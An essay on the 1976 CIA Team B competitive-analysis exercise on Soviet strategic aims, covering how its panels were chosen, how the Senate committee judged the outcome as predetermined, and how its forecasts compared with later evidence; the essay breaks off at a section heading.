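# The 1976 Team B exercise and its lessons for assessing AI capabilities and risks

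## How the 1976 exercise came about and what Team B concluded

The Team B exercise was a 1976 experiment in which the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave three panels of outside specialists access to its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The panels reached their own conclusions while government analysts wrote that year's official assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel that asked what the Soviet Union wanted its nuclear weapons for. It described a far more aggressive adversary than the official assessments had. Officials at the time called all three panels "B Teams", but the name Team B now usually means Pipes's panel alone. The other two panels, which were technical, drew much less attention.

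The United States and the Soviet Union were then in a period of détente, an easing of tension built around the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first SALT agreements, in 1972, had restricted missile defences and capped missile launchers, and negotiators were working on a second treaty. Meanwhile, the Soviet arsenal kept growing. By the mid-1970s, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the period, the question had become whether Moscow wanted parity with the United States or superiority. The issue also entered the 1976 presidential campaign. Ronald Reagan, challenging President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination, charged that Ford's administration had let the country fall behind while pursuing détente.

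Officials looked for the answer in the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies on particular questions. Analysts from several agencies draft each estimate together, and agencies that disagree record their dissents in the text. In the 1970s the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, issued the estimates as his own appraisals. The disputed estimate, NIE 11-3/8, came out every year and covered Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war. Officials drew on it when setting defence budgets and negotiating positions, so overestimating or underestimating those forces could have serious consequences.

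Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, argued in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile deployment had been too low for years. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) later made a similar complaint about judgments of Soviet aims. In 1964, American intelligence analysts saw no reason to believe that Moscow wanted to match the American number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By 1967–68 they thought it might want parity, and only in 1974–75 did they seriously consider that it might seek superiority. In May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. The critics had a real grievance, but the spending revision was more ambiguous than it looked. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, told President Ford that analysts had underestimated the Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency,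 and that this made "no difference in their force strength", according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

### From the board's letter to Bush's consent

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller and the former Pentagon research chief John S. Foster Jr., pushed for an outside review. On 8 August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George W. Anderson, gave Ford a letter about the 1974 estimate. Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, called the estimate "seriously misleading" and objected most to its judgment that for ten years the Soviets were extremely unlikely to conclude that they could attack and escape devastating retaliation. The board thought such confidence required stronger evidence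 about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the safety of American submarines and the ability of American bombers to get past Soviet air defences. The data on missile accuracy also permitted a more threatening reading, in which the explosive effect on the target was almost tenfold greater.

Anderson's main remedy was competitive analysis: having separate groups judge the same evidence independently, then comparing their conclusions. He also suggested that the agencies make their best cases for and against the claim that the country faced a serious problem.

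William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied to Ford on 21 November, after Ford had already decided to replace him. His deputy George Carver sent the letter to the agency heads, and its text appears in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals* (Carver, 1975). Colby found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community. He also objected in principle that an independent group might only warn of what the Soviets might do, whereas intelligence officers must also judge how likely each unpleasant possibility is. His reply was closer to a deferral than to the flat refusal people often remember, since he proposed that the board first read the 1975 estimate, which was about to appear, and discuss further steps afterwards.

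The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* contains the minutes of the board's meeting with the estimators on 4 December 1975. Teller complained that a central judgment conveyed "an insufficient degree of anxiety". Foster wanted to see the worst case and the best case that the data would support. Carver answered that analysts could not give a policymaker only the two extremes, because their job included saying what was most likely. Leo Cherne, who soon took over as chairman, doubted that anyone could read the new estimate as tranquil, but he sided with Teller on method because an optimistic error about nuclear weapons would be too dangerous. Both positions are defensible, since planners need the outer bounds of a threat to decide how much to insure against disaster, and they need the probabilities to decide what to expect.

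George H. W. Bush succeeded Colby early in 1976. In April the board's three-man committee on estimates, made up of Teller, Foster and the businessman Robert Galvin, proposed the experiment again. This time the agency was more willing to agree. An internal memorandum of 5 May, CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976), urged senior officials not to be "unduly defensive". Carver himself drafted ground rules for the board to sign, and on 26 May Bush approved them with a handwritten "let her fly!! OK."

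### Three panels and twelve weeks

*Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, signed by Cherne, set out those rules for Bush. The government analysts, who became Team A, would write NIE 11-3/8-76 as they had planned. Each outside panel would take one question, with the same information and deadline as Team A. The two sides would then swap drafts, meet, revise if they wished and comment in writing on each other's work. The discussions were meant to make each side defend its use of evidence before people who knew the subject equally well, and the letter twice ruled out compromise as an aim. Bush would issue the official estimate as usual and send the panels' papers with it to selected readers.

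The fullest public review of what happened next is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee stressed that Team A's civilian and military analysts came from several agencies and held a wide range of views. Senator Gary Hart noted that the Defense Department supplied more of them than either the CIA or the State Department.

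One technical panel studied Soviet air defence against low-flying bombers and the other studied ICBM accuracy. Minutes filed with CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record some of their thinking. At a joint meeting on 9 September, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel said his group rated Soviet guidance instruments more highly than the NIE did, but admitted it had no data on guidance quality in two of the newest missiles. Jim Drake of the air-defence panel thought Soviet defences could reduce the bombers getting through to perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the original force. He and his colleague Charles Lerch also said they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available. The Senate committee considered these two panels the most rewarding part of the exercise because in them the two sides learned from each other.

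Pipes's four colleagues on Team B were William Van Cleave, a professor; Daniel Graham, a retired lieutenant general; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and John Vogt, a retired Air Force general. Their advisory panel consisted of the ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss, the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze, Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Welch and Wolfowitz were serving officials, so the "outside" experts had no part in drafting the estimate but were not all from outside the government. The organisers deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. Team B acknowledged this in its introduction, and the Senate committee later criticised it.

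Team B first met on 18 August. Its members had twelve weeks, some of them less, to absorb a vast amount of material and finish a draft. They conceded that this was too little time and that the report was flawed as a result. After its panels finished their first drafts, they and Team A formally confronted one another three times. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue against well-known and practised debaters, which the Senate committee thought a needless mismatch. The two sides had little give-and-take over the broad issues when they debated Soviet objectives. The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* gives the date of Team B's report as 1 December 1976 and that of the official estimate as 21 December.

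### What Team B concluded

Team B began by criticizing the estimators' method. It said that perhaps the most serious single cause of error in the NIEs was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons and values things as one's own side does.

Team B argued that American intelligence on the Soviet Union came mostly from satellites and listening devices, which revealed weapons but not motives. Analysts therefore wrote a great deal about each missile and very little about why Moscow was building it. But they could not interpret a missile programme without some idea of its purpose, so when they did not argue openly for a view of Soviet aims, they ended up assuming one. In Team B's view, the easiest assumption was that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would want in their place. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, useful only as a threat to deter attack,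 so the analysts interpreted the Soviet build-up as an attempt to secure deterrence, largely in reaction to American programmes. They expected it to slow once Moscow felt safe and could move money to its civilian economy.

Team B wanted analysts to start from Soviet doctrine and Russian history instead. It held that Soviet leaders thought in terms of the "correlation of forces", a balance that included political strength, economic capacity and morale as well as weapons, and that they treated nuclear arms as one instrument of pressure among many. It also held that Soviet leaders were cautious because the balance was unfavourable, and that their caution would fade as the balance improved. Team B's criticism was a fair warning about method, and it identified an assumption that the estimators needed to argue for. It did not by itself establish what Soviet leaders wanted, since the estimators'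 assumption could be true even if they had not supported it.

Team B's positive claims were much stronger. It held that all the evidence pointed to an unwavering Soviet commitment to worldwide dominance, and that Moscow sought effective superiority in every branch of the military, including nuclear forces. It wrote that Soviet leaders seemed to have concluded that "nuclear war could be fought and won". In its view, they put a high priority on being able to win such a war and might feel that this ability was within reach. If they could not achieve it, they wanted enough of an advantage to be less deterred than the United States from using nuclear weapons first as a last resort. Team B therefore saw détente and SALT as ways for the Soviet Union to compete more effectively.

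Team B also raised the possibility of "a relatively short term threat cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", a danger it said the estimators had not examined carefully enough. The members did not claim to have compared the two sides' forces. They wrote that they were describing what the Russians were striving for, without trying to assess their chances of success.

Team B disagreed with the official view less than the tone of its report suggests. The 1975 estimate had already left open whether Soviet leaders were aiming at some form of nuclear superiority, calling it an "elusive question". Team B quoted the passage and called the admission gratifying, but said that the scope and vigour of Soviet programmes left little reasonable doubt that they were.

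### The leaks

On 2 December Team B met to discuss how to reach a wider audience. The CIA had refused to declassify the report. Pipes suggested that members might publish articles that avoided secret material, and Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report.

The best-known leak followed within the month. Binder (1976), in *New C.I.A. Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms*, a *New York Times* story datelined 25 December and printed the next day, reported that a grim new estimate awaited President-elect Jimmy Carter and credited outside advisers with the sombre assessment. Many accounts therefore date the leaks to the weeks after Carter's victory in November, but a contemporary article, *A New Academic Debate*, puts the first in October, during the campaign. Both dates can be right, because the Senate committee found that details reached the press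 several times while the exercise was still going on. Anything printed in October, though, could only have been based on the panels' existence or their drafts, because Team B did not finish its report until weeks later. The committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks.

### How much it changed

Press reports in December said that Team B's challenge had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". In a covering memorandum to recipients of the 1976 estimate (reproduced in Stoertz (1978), *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise*), Bush rejected the idea that Team B had put pressure on the estimators. He granted that the outside experts' views "did have some effect" and that the new estimate might give a "starker appreciation" of Soviet capabilities and objectives, but he called it the latest in a series of estimates that had become bleaker as evidence accumulated. Bush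 had an obvious interest in defending a document he had just signed. But the Senate committee, which studied the primary documents and interviewed people on both sides, also called the 180-degree claim incorrect. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst who wrote widely on the period, later judged the direct effect small. The political scientist Joshua Rovner disagrees and sees a strong influence on the estimate.

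The minutes of December 1975, eight months before Team B first met, record Cherne's remark that the 1975 estimate already conveyed more anxiety than its predecessor. The trend Bush described was real, and Team B cannot have started it. The board's influence is harder to rule out, because the board had been complaining to the President since August 1975, and Howard Stoertz, who managed the estimate, took Cherne's remark as a sign that the estimators had achieved their purpose better. Some of the added anxiety may therefore reflect the campaign that produced Team B, along with the new evidence.

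The one visible change in presentation came early in 1977, when the agencies followed up with a broader estimate of Soviet objectives, NIE 11-4-77, that set out two general lines of argument side by side. Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that work on the 1976 estimate had revealed a wide range of views within the intelligence community, on a question with very little hard evidence. He said the new document was meant to help readers understand the argument, not to resolve it. Opinion within the community about Team B's report was unsettled. The CIA's February 1977 appraisal, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, considered whether readers should revere Team B's report, discard it or take it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

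Team B's ideas spread further in public debate than in the estimates. Pipes made the case about Soviet war-winning doctrine in the magazine *Commentary* in 1977. In February 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote, in separate views attached to the Senate report, that the panel's central notion had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". He did not show that Team B had caused this change of mood in Washington, and the Soviet programmes that worried people were still under way and could also have contributed to it.

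Advocates of a larger American build-up spoke of a "window of vulnerability" around the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig links this argument to Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger, a private pressure group, both of which took Soviet modernisation as proof that Moscow wanted the ability to strike first. He argues that this ability would probably have brought Moscow no tangible political gains, because the outcome of an attack was too uncertain and the surviving American forces too formidable.

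The technical half of the argument did not depend on Team B. Stoertz had told the board in December 1975 that even under the official "best estimate," the Soviets would pose a major threat in the early 1980s to the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Team B supplied a motive by arguing that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. To anyone who accepted this, it seemed that the Soviets might try to exploit a theoretical vulnerability.

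## How the choice of panel and question settled the answer

A conclusion is predetermined if someone who knew only the panel's members and its question could have predicted it, whatever the evidence. Such a conclusion may still be true, and the people who reach it may be sincere, but it provides no new information about the question. Similarly, a man learns nothing about his weight from a scale stuck at 80 kilograms, even if he weighs 80 kilograms.

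Some invented probabilities illustrate the same point. Suppose a President thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Soviet aims are graver than his analysts believe. One panel would conclude that they are graver 95 per cent of the time if this is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false. That conclusion should raise his estimate only to 41 per cent. If a second panel would reach the same conclusion 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, its conclusion should raise his estimate to 73 per cent. He may still learn a good deal from the first panel's arguments, which his staff can check, but he learns almost nothing from its conclusion alone.

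Some respectable methods also fix something in advance. A devil's advocate argues an assigned position without having to believe it, and nobody mistakes the result for a finding. A red team attacks a plan, system or judgment to find its weaknesses, and may find none. Worst-case analysis describes what an adversary might do without estimating how likely that is. Open competitive analysis fixes only the evidence and the question, so the competing groups may agree. Readers get confused when they mistake an advocate's brief for the result of an open competition.

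### A question with one direction

Team B described its mandate as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the NIEs indicated. If so, the members also had to explain the estimates' "unsatisfactory assessments".

Team B only had to make a good case, not show that it was better than the opposing one. When the evidence is thin and ambiguous, a capable advocate can make a good case for several incompatible claims. No panel was asked to examine whether the NIEs overstated Soviet ambitions. The board had been more even-handed in 1975, when Anderson and Foster each asked for both sides of the case, but the 1976 exercise kept only the pessimistic side.

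The organisers also deliberately chose members "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, which pushed the result in the same direction. The board that had complained about the estimates helped choose the reviewers. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, reports that Bush assured the board's chairman that the panels would "conform closely to the Board members' suggestions". Several of the experts had recently published their views on the Soviet threat and their doubts about détente.

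Team B insisted that it had made every effort to look at the evidence objectively, and there is no reason to doubt that its members believed what they wrote. But they had set out to see whether a good case could be made, and they reported that "all the evidence" pointed to a Soviet drive for worldwide dominance. Rovner argues that nothing Moscow did could have changed their minds, because they took new weapons as proof of offensive intent and arms control offers as part of a plan to lull the West. "Nothing" may be too strong, since even Team B would have struggled to explain away deep cuts in Soviet forces, but his description is fair for the evidence that existed in 1976.

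### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called outside review of the NIEs legitimate and thought past estimates would have benefited from it, but it criticised how this exercise was run. In its view, the organisers had put together the objectives panel in such a way that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined", which reduced what anyone could learn from it, and had monitored the panel's procedures loosely. Team B spent much of its effort criticising much earlier NIEs, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

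The committee also criticized the agencies, and not only for the mismatch in the debates. It found the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful". It thought that military hardware dominated both documents, even though Team B had accused the estimators of studying weapons at the expense of purposes.

The committee recommended that outside critiques continue under stricter supervision, with panels that represented a broad range of expert opinion. It objected to one-sided panels, whether "hard" or "soft". It wanted estimates to state their assumptions, their reasoning and any departures from earlier estimates. It also wanted separate studies comparing Soviet and American strength, which the NIEs did not provide. It said that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers". That advice is sound, but it would not have been enough in 1976, because the wording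 of the question did much to determine the answer.

The committee did not judge whose estimates of the Soviet Union were correct. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in separate views attached to the report, thought this a fatal flaw because nobody can rate an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. He also suspected that the committee had implicitly taken a side. He was right that a procedural review cannot show that Team B was wrong. But it can show how much the panel members' agreement was worth as evidence, and the committee could assess that without knowing what Soviet leaders wanted.

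### Three panels compared

The exercise provided a rough natural experiment, because all three panels worked in the same months under the same ground rules, and members of the board helped select all of them. Yet the committee rated the two technical debates well above the one on Soviet objectives. According to Rovner, Richard Lehman, a senior CIA officer at the time, also found some of the technical debate useful, especially on air defences, but called the objectives panel "a team of howling right-wingers". Lehman was hardly neutral, but he valued some of the outside criticism, so resentment of outsiders is a less likely explanation for his anger at the objectives panel.

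The panels' composition may explain why one discussion failed and the others went well. The committee criticised only the objectives panel for representing a single "segment of the spectrum of opinion". However, Bush's covering memorandum, reproduced by Stoertz, describes the whole experiment as a test of whether people "known for their more somber views" could change the estimators' minds. If the organisers also chose the technical panels partly for their pessimism, pessimism alone cannot explain the difference.

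The nature of the question probably mattered more. Specialists arguing about a guidance system can usually agree on what measurement would settle the matter, and can admit when they lack it, as Herbst of the accuracy panel did. But no satellite photograph could show whether the Soviet leadership thought it could win a nuclear war. The best evidence for this explanation is that Pipes's panel, with the same members throughout, fared differently depending on the subject. The committee credited it with useful criticisms on certain technical intelligence questions, but found little exchange between it and the estimators on the broader issues.

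A panel's composition still matters, especially when there are few measurements to limit the effect of its members' starting opinions, because those opinions then largely become the answer. The organisers therefore most needed a mixed panel on Soviet objectives, but the committee found the narrowest range of views there. Three panels are too few to prove any of this, and other things differed between them, such as the fame of the debaters. Moreover, the committee was judging the quality of the discussion, and a panel can discuss a missile's accuracy very well and still get it wrong.

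### Was it politicization?

Politicization means bending an assessment to suit a policy, either directly or through the choice of assessors. In the Southern Methodist University interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner complains that people use the word all the time without defining it. He calls it direct when leaders step in to change particular conclusions, rewarding pliable analysts and threatening stubborn ones, and indirect when they send tacit signals about the answer they would like.

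Rovner's example of direct politicization is a 1969 dispute over the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. The Nixon administration wanted intelligence to support its case for missile defence, and the national security adviser and the Secretary of Defense both pressed the estimators to change their views. Rovner found no evidence that Ford's officials pressed the analysts in 1976 once the Team B exercise had begun. They let known hawks into the process, took no steps to protect it from bias and then left it alone. Rovner calls this kind of politicization "a sin of omission".

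Rovner attributes the decision to electoral politics and sees it as a gesture to the Republican right. Ford privately hoped to revive arms control after the election, but in mid-May 1976 Reagan led him by 468 committed delegates to 318, and Bush approved the exercise on 26 May. The timing is suggestive, but Rovner concedes that Bush's reasons are unclear and that historians disagree about them. Some think Bush was shielding Ford, and another thinks he simply agreed with the critics. The primaries also cannot explain why the board had asked for the exercise in August 1975, well before Reagan became a serious threat.

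Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* traces the wish for rival estimates back further, to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet arsenal began to outgrow the forecasts. In 1966 one official proposed that a group of "inside and outside experts" reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House aide dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 outside review that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength. The officials who wanted competition therefore had a long-standing grievance about the estimates, while sceptics could cite a precedent for worrying about the conclusions such panels reached.

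Senator Gary Hart took the harshest view. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Since the agencies could already record dissents, he saw no need for outsiders to add more. He thought worst-case analysis had real value but should not become the main basis of an estimate. Hart relied on the board's correspondence, which does show that its members disliked the conclusions. But people seldom demand a review of conclusions they like, and in his letter Anderson had pointed to real gaps in the evidence. Wallop also had a good reply on dissent, which he said the estimates had until recently confined to "little footnotes".

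Wallop also objected that the word "predetermined" accused Team B of academic dishonesty, but the word need not imply that. In *How Do I Deal With Politicization?*, Pherson and Pherson quote a definition of politicization by Jack Davis, a former national intelligence officer, that covers both deliberate distortion and a conspicuous disregard for sound method, "even if unmotivated". Under that definition, honest people can produce a politicized assessment if someone else chose them badly.

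Team B brought a similar charge against the estimators, saying they were sometimes inclined to minimise the Soviet build-up because of its implications for détente and arms talks. It attributed this to their awareness of the policy stakes, not to orders from above. If that was true, the official estimates suffered from indirect politicization in the opposite direction. Rovner notes that Richard Betts, another political scientist, has called the Team B episode "balanced politicization". But opposite slants cancel out only if they are about equally strong and the reader knows about both.

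### The case for an open advocate

Moynihan offered the best defence of a one-sided panel. He argued that the exercise was mainly meant to find out why earlier estimates had misled their readers, and that it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with those estimates. In 1962, he wrote, a similar exercise might have called for strategists who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Competition was supposed to make comfortable committees face the weak points in their arguments. He also thought any panel would look biased to people who disliked its findings.

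His argument works well for diagnosing a known error, and the NIEs did contain one. Rovner recounts that three current and former intelligence officers reviewed ten years of NIEs in early 1976 and found that the estimates of the mid- and late 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces. They also found that the NIEs had a good record of detecting new weapons but had overestimated how fast Moscow would deploy missile defences, so the mistakes ran in both directions. More importantly, Team B also gave its own account of what Soviet leaders currently wanted, and people chosen because they think the last estimate was too low are poorly placed to recognise when a new one is too high.

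A one-sided panel can still be useful if everyone knows it is an advocate and an opponent of equal standing answers it, as in a courtroom. Team B nominally met the first condition, since its report disclosed how the organisers had chosen the members and stated on the opening page that the views were the authors' own. But the report was top secret, and the public learned of the panel through garbled leaks.

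The exercise failed the second condition. Team A was outmatched in debate, and it had to produce a balanced estimate on a much wider subject rather than argue an opposing brief. Its members also included Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, who largely agreed with Team B. Rovner quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman, who concluded that "the two estimates did not engage". Bush told readers of the 1976 estimate that the experiment was still incomplete and that he could not yet judge its value, but by then one side's conclusions had leaked to the press.

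Team B's own proposals for future exercises would have fixed only part of this problem. In *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues suggested that perhaps every second year a new group of outsiders should "play the adversary role", with full access to the evidence and a different membership each time. They admitted that these experts would have biases too. Changing the members would help if the organisers also chose people with different opinions, but the proposal did not require this. The team's report would also go straight to the President and the Secretaries of State and Defense, who would read one side's case before other agencies could criticise it.

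Elsewhere in the same paper, Pipes and colleagues said NIEs should set out each reasonable interpretation of the evidence, with its pros and cons, and assess how likely each one was. Team B's own report did not do this for Soviet objectives. The broader estimate of early 1977 came closer by presenting two rival lines of argument.

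## Which of Team B's estimates failed, and what its defenders say

Senator Wallop complained that the Senate committee had never asked whether Team B was right. In early 1978 nobody could have said much about the accuracy of its weapons forecasts, because most of them ran into the 1980s. Historians can now check them against what the Soviet Union built. A fair assessment must also check the official estimates, because Team B offered its views as a correction to them, and its forecasts could have been poor but still more accurate than the official ones.

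### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared Team B's claims with later evidence and concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved to be wrong". The table lists the main claims with the official view and the outcome.

| Subject | Team B, 1976 | Official estimators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire medium bomber | Perhaps 500 by early 1984, with the range to attack the United States | Mainly for use against Europe and China | 235 by 1984, mainly for use around the Soviet periphery |
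| SS-16 and SS-20 mobile missiles | SS-16 programme would continue; SS-20s could quickly become intercontinental | SS-16 programme would stay small; no discussion of conversion | No SS-16s deployed, no SS-20s converted |
| Missile defence | Mobile components plus anti-aircraft missiles could give a significant capability | Existing anti-aircraft missiles unsuitable; research mainly a hedge | No mobile system |
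| Directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) | Scale of the effort "difficult to overestimate" | Less emphasis on the threat | No such missile defence in service |
| Military spending | No constraint from the civilian economy, then or in the foreseeable future | Civilian needs would restrain it, but growth of 4–5% a year from 1976 | Growth of about 2% a year from 1976 |
| Finding missile submarines | Some new systems possibly in service already | Little potential for success within ten years | No such threat appeared |

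Garthoff sometimes presents Team B's possibilities as predictions. Team B wrote "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers and said mobile components "could produce" a missile defence. But its hedged claims all suggested a greater Soviet threat, and it used them to support a conclusion about Soviet aims that it barely hedged.

That argument depended heavily on the Backfire forecast. Team B conceded that the bomber might be meant only for Europe and China, since the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had done little refuelling practice. It doubted this partly because a smaller new bomber, the Fencer, could already reach most NATO targets. Team B reasoned that once 500 Backfires joined the Fencers, the Soviets would have more aircraft than those missions required. With fewer than half that number of Backfires, the argument is far weaker.

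Team B did better on the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that shared its first two stages with the intercontinental SS-16. It correctly expected the Soviets to produce the SS-20 in large numbers. Nobody in the intelligence agencies disputed that a third stage would give the SS-20 intercontinental range, so Team B was right to want the estimators to discuss that possibility. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviets planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985, but found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in the SALT II negotiations. The official estimators came closest on the SS-16, predicting that the Soviets would probably give up the mobile version if they got a treaty.

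Both sides misjudged the trend in Soviet military spending. Team B saw no sign of economic restraint just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of their military budget. The CIA's analysts had expected restraint but missed it when it happened. They did not work out until 1982 that growth since 1976 had averaged about 2 per cent a year and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. The slowdown contradicts the relentless build-up that Team B described, though it does not prove that civilian needs were the cause.

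Team B also took Soviet civil defence very seriously. It cited a Soviet goal of keeping casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million and saw no reason to think the Soviets would fail to hold them to an acceptable level. A few years later the CIA calculated that even with full sheltering and evacuation there would be about 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million deaths. With little or no preparation, it calculated that 85 million people would die, though no war has tested these estimates or Team B's judgement.

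Team B's most important forecast was a political one, that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to mount direct military challenges to vital Western interests. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 partly fits this warning of bolder behaviour. But in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unusually intense watch for a surprise Western nuclear attack, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in Soviet superiority. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for radical disarmament.

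Garthoff, Team B's harshest critic, was himself a party to the debate, having published a critique of this way of inferring Soviet intentions in 1978. His counts of bombers and missiles do not depend on his opinions, but his overall verdict is too sweeping. The Intelligence Community Staff, who served the Director of Central Intelligence across all the agencies, wrote an appraisal in February 1977 that the CIA later released. They complained that Team B's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", but they found its main criticism, that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives, "close to the mark". Garthoff also writes that critics of mirror-imaging overlooked how it distorted estimates of Soviet forces facing Europe and Asia, but Team B had accused the estimators of "unabashed mirror-imaging" in their treatment of those forces. Anne Cahn, whose detailed history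 of the episode Garthoff praises, was just as critical of Team B and subtitled her book *The Right Attacks the CIA*.

### Reading silence as evidence

Team B's weakest reasoning was about submarines. American missile submarines could hide in the ocean and retaliate after almost any attack, so a Soviet method of finding them would have been a disaster for the United States. The official estimators thought the Soviets had little chance of developing one within ten years.

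Team B first replied that nobody knew enough to be so confident. Since the mid-1960s the Soviets had invested heavily in detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as their wakes or their effect on the earth's magnetic field. American analysts had a poor grasp of some of the technologies involved. Team B sensibly asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists.

Given the size of the Soviet effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have put some systems into service. It did not offer the simpler explanation that the problem was very hard and the research had not succeeded.

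Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what went wrong. Suppose an analyst begins with a 5 per cent probability that a working system exists. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that American intelligence will see no sign of it, because the Soviets are good at hiding things. If it does not, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing, with the remaining 5 per cent allowing for false alarms. The probability that a system exists, given that nobody has seen one, is then

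(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.9325, or about 3 per cent.

Finding no evidence of a system should therefore make the analyst slightly less worried that one exists. The effect is small because a hidden system would often go unseen. A large research budget might justify starting with a probability of 20 per cent instead of 5, but the lack of evidence would still lower it from there.

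Silence raises the probability that a system exists only if silence is more likely with a system than without one. This could happen if Soviet researchers normally tested in the open and went quiet once they had something worth hiding. If silence were 90 per cent likely with a working system and 50 per cent likely without one, the same analyst should raise the probability from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. To make this argument, Team B needed evidence that visible activity had stopped and a reason to think success was the cause, but it offered neither.

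American analysts had already argued over a real pause of this kind. Garthoff recounts that the Soviets stopped testing their first intercontinental missile for a long period in 1958–59. Air Force intelligence thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. Analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy suspected unsolved problems, and they were right. In 1961 the Soviets had four of these missiles in place.

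### Missile accuracy

The dispute over missile accuracy is a harder case, because the outsiders were the technical panel whose debates the Senate committee had praised. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should land.

Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party leadership, to compare American estimates with Soviet data. In the mid-1970s American analysts put the error of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads at about 470 metres. The accuracy panel argued that the missiles were more accurate. The analysts resisted at first, but after 1976 they generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the original official estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and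 the revision overstated it further.

The next mistake had greater consequences. In late 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of these missiles. American analysts estimated their error at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 430 metres. Podvig's figures come from tests over a shorter distance than a real attack would have covered, and he notes that they would need adjusting for full range.

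A standard approximation shows why such differences mattered. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where C is the circular error probable. If R is 300 metres, a round number chosen for illustration, an error of 250 metres gives one warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo and two independent warheads an 86 per cent chance. An error of 390 metres lowers those chances to 34 and 56 per cent. A surprise attack might be able to destroy most of the American land-based force with the smaller error, but would leave hundreds of missiles able to reply with the larger one.

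In 1981 the official estimators said a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could be expected to destroy 75 to 80 per cent of its targets. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991.

It is less clear how much of this the panel caused. Garthoff attributes the overestimates of the late 1970s to the new missile tests, which seemed to go better than expected, and says outside pressure had no influence on them. His explanation fits the improved missiles well, but it does not explain the earlier revision from 470 to 400 metres, which followed the panel's challenge. The panel probably deserves some blame for that smaller change and little for the later one. Either way, its discussion was well run but did not produce a correct answer. Herbst had admitted that the panel lacked some of the data it needed, and courteous argument could not make up for that.

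### The official estimators' record

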